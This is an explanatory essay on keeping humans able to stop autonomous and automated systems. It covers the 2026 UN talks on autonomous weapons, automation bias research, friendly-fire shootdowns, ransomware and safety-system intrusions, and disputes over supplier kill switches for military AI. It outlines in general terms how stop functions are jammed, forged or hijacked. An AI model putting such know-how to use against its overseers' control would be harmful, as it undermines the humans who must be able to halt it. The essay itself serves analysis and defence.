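The group adopted its final version by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Some form of the deactivation measure probably survived. In a statement to the meeting on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep several parts of the draft, including the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon. Its later account, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), lists what the final text lost, and deactivation is not on the list. Neither document gives the final wording, so whether "and/or" remained is uncertain, but "deactivate or neutralize" would leave designers much the same choice.

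Other cuts weakened the case for built-in limits. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the countries that insisted on changes, and the final text no longer refers to design and development. A commander can choose the hours and area on the day of an attack, but can't add a self-destruct mechanism that the designers left out. The text also no longer refers to predictability and reliability, so it is harder to see where a figure like the mine protocol's 1 in 1,000 would fit.

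Governments also disagreed about how firm the measures should be. A draft of 3 September added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement and control. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, according to an automatic transcript of that day's debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that governments could treat the control measures as an "optional menu". Turkey, by contrast, told the meeting the next day that the elements created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty (United Nations transcripts).

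Russia wanted the text to say that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The American delegate replied that some rules do depend on the technology, and named those on mines and incendiary weapons. The delegate was right, and the 30-day and 120-day limits for mines are a good example. The same point is also a reason to write equally specific rules for autonomous weapons.

### The November conference

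The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story on WFTV, reports that their effort failed and that any single country can block an agreement because the convention works by consensus.

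Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years. The experts will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS). This wording means that governments have not yet committed to writing a treaty.

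Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference, up from 76 in September. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes.

The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, Anews reported. It wants binding rules that prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The two kinds of weapon are alike in that the person who sets them does not know who will set them off.

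Russia argues that existing law is enough. Its delegate told the September meeting that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Russia also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. The United States opposed binding rules too, RTS reported. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the United States had suggested a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking treaty talks.

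Russia's argument is reasonable for general principles, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which already apply to every weapon. It is weaker for engineering limits, because no general principle specifies whether an abandoned drone should deactivate after an hour or a month, or how often the mechanism may fail. Governments had to negotiate those figures for mines, and Amended Protocol II still let countries delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they had already made. If the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, drones built before then could stay in service well into the 2030s.

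### A drone that waits like a mine

The United States sets its own limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09, but the directive does not apply to mines. This exclusion caused few problems when mines could not move. But a drone that lands beside a road, waits two days and then attacks a passing truck has much the same effect as an anti-vehicle mine, and it is not obvious which rules apply to it.

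Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition on or near the ground that explodes because a person or vehicle is present, close by or touching it. The drone arguably falls outside this definition because it first takes off and flies to its target. If so, the directive applies, and the drone needs limits on time and area. If the Pentagon classified it as a mine, those limits would no longer apply, and the protocol would require self-destruction and a backup only as far as feasible. A cautious designer would meet both sets of rules by including a clock that runs while the drone is on the ground, a boundary around the stretch of road, and a firing circuit that cannot work once the battery is flat.

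## Giving people time and means to take over

A weapon's time limit or boundary is set before launch, so a person has to step in if a friendly patrol enters the area earlier than planned. Industrial plants also rely on people to handle faults that no automatic trip covers. Designers often count on human intervention as the last safeguard without checking whether anyone could act in time.

A takeover has five steps. The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and then the system has to respond.

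### Thirty seconds

Suppose a missile flies towards a base at 300 metres a second and the radar first detects it 9 kilometres away, 30 seconds before impact. The crew wants to destroy it at least 1.5 kilometres out, so that the debris misses the base. The times in the table are invented. They assume a trained operator who is awake and at the console, and an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second.

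| Step | Time | Missile's distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the alarm sounds and the operator turns to the screen | 3 s | 8.1 km |
| Understand: work out what it is and whether friendly aircraft are near | 8 s | 5.7 km |
| Decide | 5 s | 4.2 km |
| Act: press the switches | 2 s | 3.6 km |
| System response: launch the interceptor, which flies to the missile | 5 s | 2.1 km |

The operator could have taken about two seconds longer. A phone call to ask whether a neighbouring unit has an aircraft in that direction might take 15 seconds, so the missile would hit before the operator could fire. Halving the decision time would save only 2.5 seconds, while a mast-mounted radar that detected the missile at 18 kilometres would add 30.

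If a new missile appears every 10 seconds, an operator who needs 18 seconds to review each one will be too late for the second. If practice cuts the review to 12 seconds, each missile still waits two seconds longer than the one before, and the operator finishes reviewing the sixth 22 seconds after it appears, which is also too late. A second operator would clear this queue. But if six missiles appeared together, two operators could review only two in time.

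Designers can instead let the system fire unless an operator stops it, as in operator-supervised weapons. The operator still has the same 20 seconds, but running out of time can mean shooting down a friendly aircraft rather than failing to intercept a missile.

People also vary far more than the table suggests. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. The drivers had no reason to hurry because there was no emergency, but the experiment timed only how long they took to resume control, not how long they needed to understand a strange situation.

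### Bainbridge's ironies

More time helps only if the operator still knows how to run the process. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes this less likely. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, mostly watching for faults and taking over when one appears. These tasks become harder as the automation improves, because the operator gets less practice.

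Manual skill fades without use, so someone who ran a plant well years ago but has only watched it since may now perform like a beginner. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new setting in a few smooth steps, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around its target. In the reactor, an out-of-practice operator might open the coolant valve too far, close it too far, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections caused the temperature swings. These mistakes are especially dangerous because operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong.

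Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over within a minute has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails, as one did silently in Ohio. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. If the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more data, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

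*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research into process plants and cockpits and does not report an experiment. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields. Such case studies can show that a problem persists but not how common it is.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have since measured part of the problem, called automation bias. This is people's tendency to rely on what a machine reports, or does not report, instead of checking for themselves.

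In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how a computer aid affected the decisions of 80 students. The students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching its gauges, and half of them had a computer that warned of problems. The computer was usually right, but it missed six problems. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59% of these, compared with 97% for students without it. At other times the computer recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted. The students followed it about 65% of the time, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right.

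In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied why people stop checking automated systems. Their 24 volunteers did two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, but about 82% when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes. A separate group whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults, whether or not the reliability varied.

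Operators miss such faults because they have other work and shift their attention away from whatever has given them the least trouble, so laziness alone does not explain these errors. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than a missile crew, but airline pilots made the same kinds of error in a related simulator study, so experience does not fully prevent them.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire unless an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything else would be flying. He had found in early studies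 that the automatic mode coped badly with unusual situations. The Army originally advised against using it, but that changed during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic operation. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but failed to persuade the Army.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Patriot computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The programmed criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to fit the jet's descent.

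The aircraft did not respond to IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which a transponder answers a coded radio challenge. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the transponder, and found that some such failures gave the aircrew no warning. The Patriot battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted IFF code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio and did not have the full air picture.

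The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. US Central Command found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

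Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody took a second look. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. With no real missile to hit, the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

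The standby order was a sensible attempt to give people time, but it turned the "ready" switch into a firing switch without changing the switch's label. The console should have shown what would happen next, for example that any launcher made ready would immediately fire on the displayed track.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. It also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which Patriot engaged enemy missiles nine times while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

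Those figures help to explain why trusting the computer seemed reasonable. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But Patriot crews engaged only 11 targets, including those two aircraft, so 18% of the targets they fired at were friendly. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the second rate, but crews learn only the first from years of uneventful operation.

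The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is more pessimistic, and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in. The Army changed the training so that crews practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the training substantially longer, and crews still moved on to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley's view fits the experiments better, because an operator who has authority but no independent view of the situation will usually approve what the computer proposes.

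Time for better training may be hard to find. In July 2025 the US Army called Patriot its "most stressed force element" and planned four more battalions (Trevithick, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*).

### The Gettysburg

Requiring a person to make every decision to fire would not rule out mistakes like those in the Patriot cases. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg ordered missiles fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One crew ejected before the missile destroyed their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

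The Navy published its heavily redacted investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times (2025), the ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and somebody had tagged the two jets "unknown". The crew mistook them for cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the fleet.

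IFF should have corrected the mistake, but it was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know that. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports this, and adds that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. The investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

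Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have been too late for the second jet. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, and luck, rather than a working stop procedure, kept them from firing at it.

In both the Tornado and the Gettysburg cases, crews took a missing reply as evidence of an enemy when the identification equipment was broken. A display should distinguish between an aircraft that did not reply and a failure in the equipment that sends the challenge. If that equipment fails, the display should change every identification that depended on it to "uncertain". Broken transponders need a separate check. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete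 an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover all failures.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives, TWZ reports. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" and poor cohesion. Such backup means a junior sailor who doubts the target speaks up and the captain listens, and it requires people who have practised together.

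### Norsk Hydro by hand

In an industrial plant, people may have days to take over, but the job may need skills the company no longer has. On 19 March 2019, ransomware (software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment) hit thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro sites in about 40 countries. The Norwegian aluminium company, which had 35,000 employees, refused to pay, isolated its plants from the network and rebuilt its systems from backups.

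The company's hydroelectric stations ran normally. The smelters kept going with more manual work, so their metal did not solidify. Email still worked on phones and tablets because another company hosted it. The worst damage was in the division that presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames. That division ran at about half its usual output in the first days, and its building-products unit nearly stopped.

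Many of the presses still worked, but the workers lacked information, such as which customer had ordered which shape, in what alloy, and how hot and fast to run the press. They used printed orders and old paper records, and the BBC reported that some long-retired workers came back to help run production the old way. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Hydro could still call on some of those people, but a company attacked in 2040 may not be able to.

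Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner (roughly 65 to 75 million dollars), mostly from lost production and sales. Without the manual work the cost would surely have been higher, though nobody knows by how much. Hydro was also fortunate that the attackers reached its office computers but not its controllers and safety systems, because running by hand might then have been unsafe.

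A useful manual drill would therefore take away the information as well as the automation. A factory could run one line for a shift from printed orders, with the office network switched off, and record what information the workers had to ask for. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them a simulator. Since unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Hawley similarly criticises Patriot's "rote drills". If every missile the computer reports in training is real, the crew learns that the computer is always right. Some exercises should include a friendly jet with a failed transponder, and the instructor should praise the crew that holds fire.

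### A thousand cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to the statement, which CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reprints, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

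San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account. It reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not disclose how many cars it had for each remote operator.

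A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 employees answering the cars' questions. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so together the employees can give 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a question every two hours, or about eight a minute across the fleet, and the employees are idle most of the time. In a blackout, each car sends a question after every 10 minutes of driving. With all the cars driving, that would be 100 questions a minute, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new questions, so the queue stops growing when about 600 cars are standing still, each for about 15 minutes.

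The company could hire 30 more people, but they would have almost nothing to do until the next blackout. It would be cheaper to let the cars settle three-quarters of these questions themselves, leaving at most 25 a minute for staff. Waymo chose something similar when it announced an update to let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reports. With this approach, people no longer check some of the doubtful cases. One employee could also answer a whole group of questions at once, for example by confirming that every signal in a district is dark.

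Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems fair, but the two are hard to separate because the designers decided when a car would request help and what it would do while it waited. Some of the taxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that remote help may work poorly in this situation if each car is handled independently. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how companies use remote operators.

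Anyone who staffs a control room should therefore plan for shared failures, as with drones that depend on one satellite network.

### Alarms people can act on

A shared fault also floods operators with alarms. Before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. British investigators found that the system had too many alarms and did too little to show which ones mattered.

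Each alarm should have a defined action and sound early enough for the operator to complete it. If a reactor operator needs five minutes to start a backup pump, an alarm that sounds two minutes before the danger point comes too late. Events that require no action should be logged without an alarm. When one fault causes many others, the screen should show the likely cause first and group the rest beneath it.

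Automation can also hide a developing problem by compensating for it. If the reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog, the computer opens the coolant valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays at 80 degrees until the valve is fully open. A temperature alarm sounds only then, but an alarm on the valve's position could give days of warning. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should monitor unusual control movements and should fail obviously, not gradually.

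### When nobody can help in time

Designers should compare the time available with a slow operator's response, not an average one. The uncooled reactor batch described at the start had a margin of about 12 minutes. At night, an operator in another building might take two minutes to notice the alarm, five to walk over, five to understand the problem and one to act. That adds up to 13 minutes, so the reactor needs automatic protection. Designers of European nuclear plants commonly assume that operators will take no effective action in the first 30 minutes of an accident.

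Bainbridge would shut a process down automatically whenever that is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, she considers a reliable automatic response necessary at any cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. With slower failures, automation can buy time. For example, closing a reactor's feed valve does not fully deal with the failure, but it may give the operator hours instead of minutes to respond.

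A machine that requests help needs a plan for when no one replies. A taxi that stops in a traffic lane to wait has not reached a safe state, as the delayed ambulance showed. If no reply comes within, say, 30 seconds, the taxi should pull over somewhere legal while it still can, and keep clear of fire stations and hospital entrances.

Air defence has no safe default, because holding fire can kill people just as firing can. Commanders have to choose the default beforehand, according to what is in the sky. Automatic fire may be justified during a mass missile attack when friendly aircraft are on the ground. In Iraq in 2003, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged, and a battery with poor communications could not tell which flights were near it. The better default there would have been to hold fire on anything that might be an aircraft, even though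 a real anti-radiation missile could then have destroyed the radar and killed its crew.

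## Protecting the stop function from attack and misuse

Over one weekend in August 2023, false "radio-stop" signals, which activate trains' emergency brakes, stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in Poland, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that police arrested two men whom they accused of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. Two days later, more unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

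The railway could have required a code before each signal, but a driver who sees a lorry stuck on a crossing has only seconds to act. Making a stop command harder to forge can also make it harder to send, so it may fail in an emergency. Designers can instead make a machine stop whenever it loses its signal, but then anyone with a jammer can stop it.

A forged stop command can also do worse than cause delays. In July 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned about radio devices at the rear of American trains, which can apply the brakes there on command. They do too little to verify who sent the command. Luczak, in *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that a false command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail.

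### Jamming as a trigger

How much an enemy gains by jamming depends partly on how the machine recovers. Suppose a turret's permission to fire lapses after 30 seconds without contact. If the operator can renew it as soon as the link returns, the enemy has to keep jamming to stop the gun from firing, and the signal gives away the jammer's position. But if a soldier has to walk for five minutes to reset the gun by hand, a burst of just over 30 seconds disarms it for at least five minutes, about ten times as long as the jamming. A manual reset is still sensible for the reactor, where restarting is dangerous.

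Designers should ask what an enemy would gain by triggering each fallback. If a boat scuttles itself soon after losing its link, an enemy can sink it with a cheap jammer. If a drone flies home when it loses its link, jamming protects the enemy's position, which is why some drones instead lock on to a target and finish the attack. For a turret in a fixed position, a buried cable is better, because an enemy who jams the radio must also dig up the cable to break the link.

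Repeated jamming may also lead owners to lengthen the timeout or switch off the fallback, just as plant operators bypass a trip that keeps stopping production. The fallback then acts late or not at all when the machine's controller really fails.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | What it helps to block | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Forged orders | A genuine order fails if somebody has loaded the wrong key |
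| Two-person authority | One disloyal or mistaken person | The order fails if either person is missing |
| Hard-wired local stop | Interference over a network | Somebody has to be beside the machine |
| Separate safety equipment | An intruder moving from normal control into the safety system | The owners buy and test a second set of equipment |
| One-way data link | Commands entering through a monitoring connection | Engineers have to visit the site to change settings |
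| Tamper protection | Unauthorised changes to the equipment itself | A false alarm can lock out the owners |

To authenticate a command, the sender's computer combines the message, its number and a secret key to calculate a short code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. With a 64-bit code, a blind guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts, and the message number prevents anyone from reusing an old order. The calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second, so the main difficulty is distributing the keys. In 2003 the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado could not use one of its identification codes because nobody had loaded it. A "cease fire" order would fail in the same way if its key were missing. Authentication also does not protect against jamming or an insider who has the key.

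Requiring two people to agree suits orders to start something dangerous but seldom suits orders to stop it, because a genuine order is more likely to fail when it needs both of them. A turret guarding a fence should accept "cease fire" from any one operator, and perhaps require two to restore permission to fire. Letting one person stop the system would be wrong for an aircraft engine or a turret that shoots down rockets, because a false stop there can kill people.

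A local stop button with its own wire to the motor's power supply avoids most of these problems. It works well in a factory, but nobody can reach it on a drone in flight.

One-way links suit plants whose managers want to see safety data from their offices. The hardware has only a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the office side, so nothing can travel back. Tamper protection ranges from locked cabinets to circuits that erase a drone's cryptographic keys when somebody opens its case. This keeps the keys from an enemy who captures the drone, but if a hard landing sets off the circuit, the drone will also reject commands from its own crew.

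### Triton

In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia for no apparent reason. Specialists from the controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems shut down part of the plant again, while the control room's screens looked normal. Investigators then found malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety system. This account comes from E&E News, which identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea and reports that the intruders had compromised at least six safety controllers and that the plant stayed down for more than a week. However, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) states that no third party has confidently identified the company.

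The intruders had reached the controllers meant to prevent a disaster. These monitored burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) states that Triton's design gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

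The plant tripped because of bugs in the Triton malware, according to the FBI. The security company FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), found that the program code in the controllers' redundant processors had failed a validation check. The controllers treated this as an internal fault and shut the process down. The fail-safe design worked, but partly by luck, since a more careful intruder might not have caused a trip.

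If the intruders had disabled the protection silently, the plant would probably have kept producing until a temperature or pressure became dangerous, and the safety system would then have failed to shut it down. In the earlier reactor example, losing the safety system would raise the rate of explosions from one every 10,000 years to one every 10. Even that rate may be too low, because it assumes that dangerous conditions arise by chance. Investigators at Petro Rabigh concluded that the intruders had also breached the normal control system, which might have let them create dangerous conditions themselves. Julian Gutmanis, who helped lead the investigation, described the worst case as explosions and a release of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas.

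The intruders' aim is less certain. FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, argued that their persistence suggests they wanted more than a shutdown, which they could have caused far more easily. Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while it appeared normal. That allegation comes from an indictment and has not been tested at trial.

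Each controller had a mode that allowed reprogramming, and some already had one of the cheapest defences, a physical key that a person had to turn to select that mode. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in this mode. The FBI recommends regular checks of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. Jeffries and colleagues also criticise the poor separation of the safety network. As further layers of protection, they recommend safety logic built from relays and pressure relief valves, which have no software for an intruder to change.

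The June trip was a missed warning. When a safety system trips and nobody can find a faulty sensor or a real danger, the owners should have a security specialist examine the system before restarting.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's later *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents.

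| Site | View and command | Production |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Grid companies lost both | Continued |
| Large heat and power plant | Security software blocked the attack on its office computers | No interruption reported |
| Smaller heat and power plant | Staff could not restart or reprogram several controllers | Turbine stopped briefly, but customers kept heat and electricity |

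The farms kept generating because their generating equipment did not depend on the equipment the attackers had damaged, which carried data and commands between the farms and the grid companies. If the grid had needed less power that afternoon, the companies could not have turned the farms down remotely. At two sites the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. A site like that can look healthy from its output even though the grid company can no longer monitor or control it remotely and some of its protection is disabled.

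CERT Polska acknowledges that the attackers could have used their access to disrupt generation, but cites analyses showing that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister who said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The large plant supplies heat to about that many customers, so the more realistic danger was probably a loss of heating.

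At the smaller plant, the attackers used a stop function to disrupt operations. Staff said that somebody had put the controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password, which shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system. At about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. As in Saudi Arabia, the first explanation was wrong. Maintenance was under way, so the company blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information.

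Protecting the stop command would not have been enough here, because the attackers also blocked the restart. A plant needs offline backups and a way to regain access to its controllers without the network, and its staff should routinely copy the logs before a reset. CERT Polska also recommends that plants treat the private mobile networks linking them to grid companies as untrusted. A plant that can neither influence how such a network is set up nor verify its security should trust it no more than the open internet.

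### Who should hold the off switch

A supplier may be able to remotely stop a machine that depends on its software. In March 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, described AI contracts with dozens of restrictions, some ruling out planning operations that might lead to explosions. He said that if an operator broke the terms, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* reports no case of a supplier doing this, and Michael did not name the company. Days earlier, the defence secretary had declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it would not give up restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In October Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates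 for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

The June 2026 White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval", AI systems that troops depend on. It is unclear whether the approval condition applies only to modifying a system or also to disabling it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that the condition applies to both, since it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. If so, a supplier could keep an off switch that works only when the government agrees.

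Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to one year. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches" with termination as the backstop. Termination may deter a supplier, but it does not restart a system that the supplier has already switched off. A contract clause that forbids using a kill switch has the same weakness, because the switch remains in place. Running the software on government computers with no connection to the supplier removes the switch, but also prevents the supplier from sending urgent corrections.

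The government's case against off switches held by suppliers is strong even if every supplier is trustworthy. A switch at the supplier's headquarters gives an enemy another target, and a single intrusion there could disable every machine at once. Troops also cannot plan around a stop whose timing depends on how a company interprets its terms of service.

The supplier may be the first to discover a fault, because it sees problems from many customers. Suppose a targeting program on 200 vehicles makes one serious error in every 1,000 hours of use, and each vehicle runs for 10 hours a day. The fleet would then have two errors a day, and waiting five days for approval to switch the program off would allow about 10 more. An immediate halt would prevent those errors but would take all 200 vehicles out of service together, possibly during an attack. At Lohatla, the gun's manufacturer had no way to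 switch the gun off, but it also failed to warn South Africa that a pin had broken abroad.

Misuse is a harder problem because the party that must approve the halt may be the one misusing the product. Michael argued that no company should dictate policies beyond what Congress has passed, which is a fair objection to a private veto over military operations. But a supplier that can neither restrict use in advance nor stop it later can do little except refuse the sale, and Anthropic's case suggests that holding out for restrictions can be costly.

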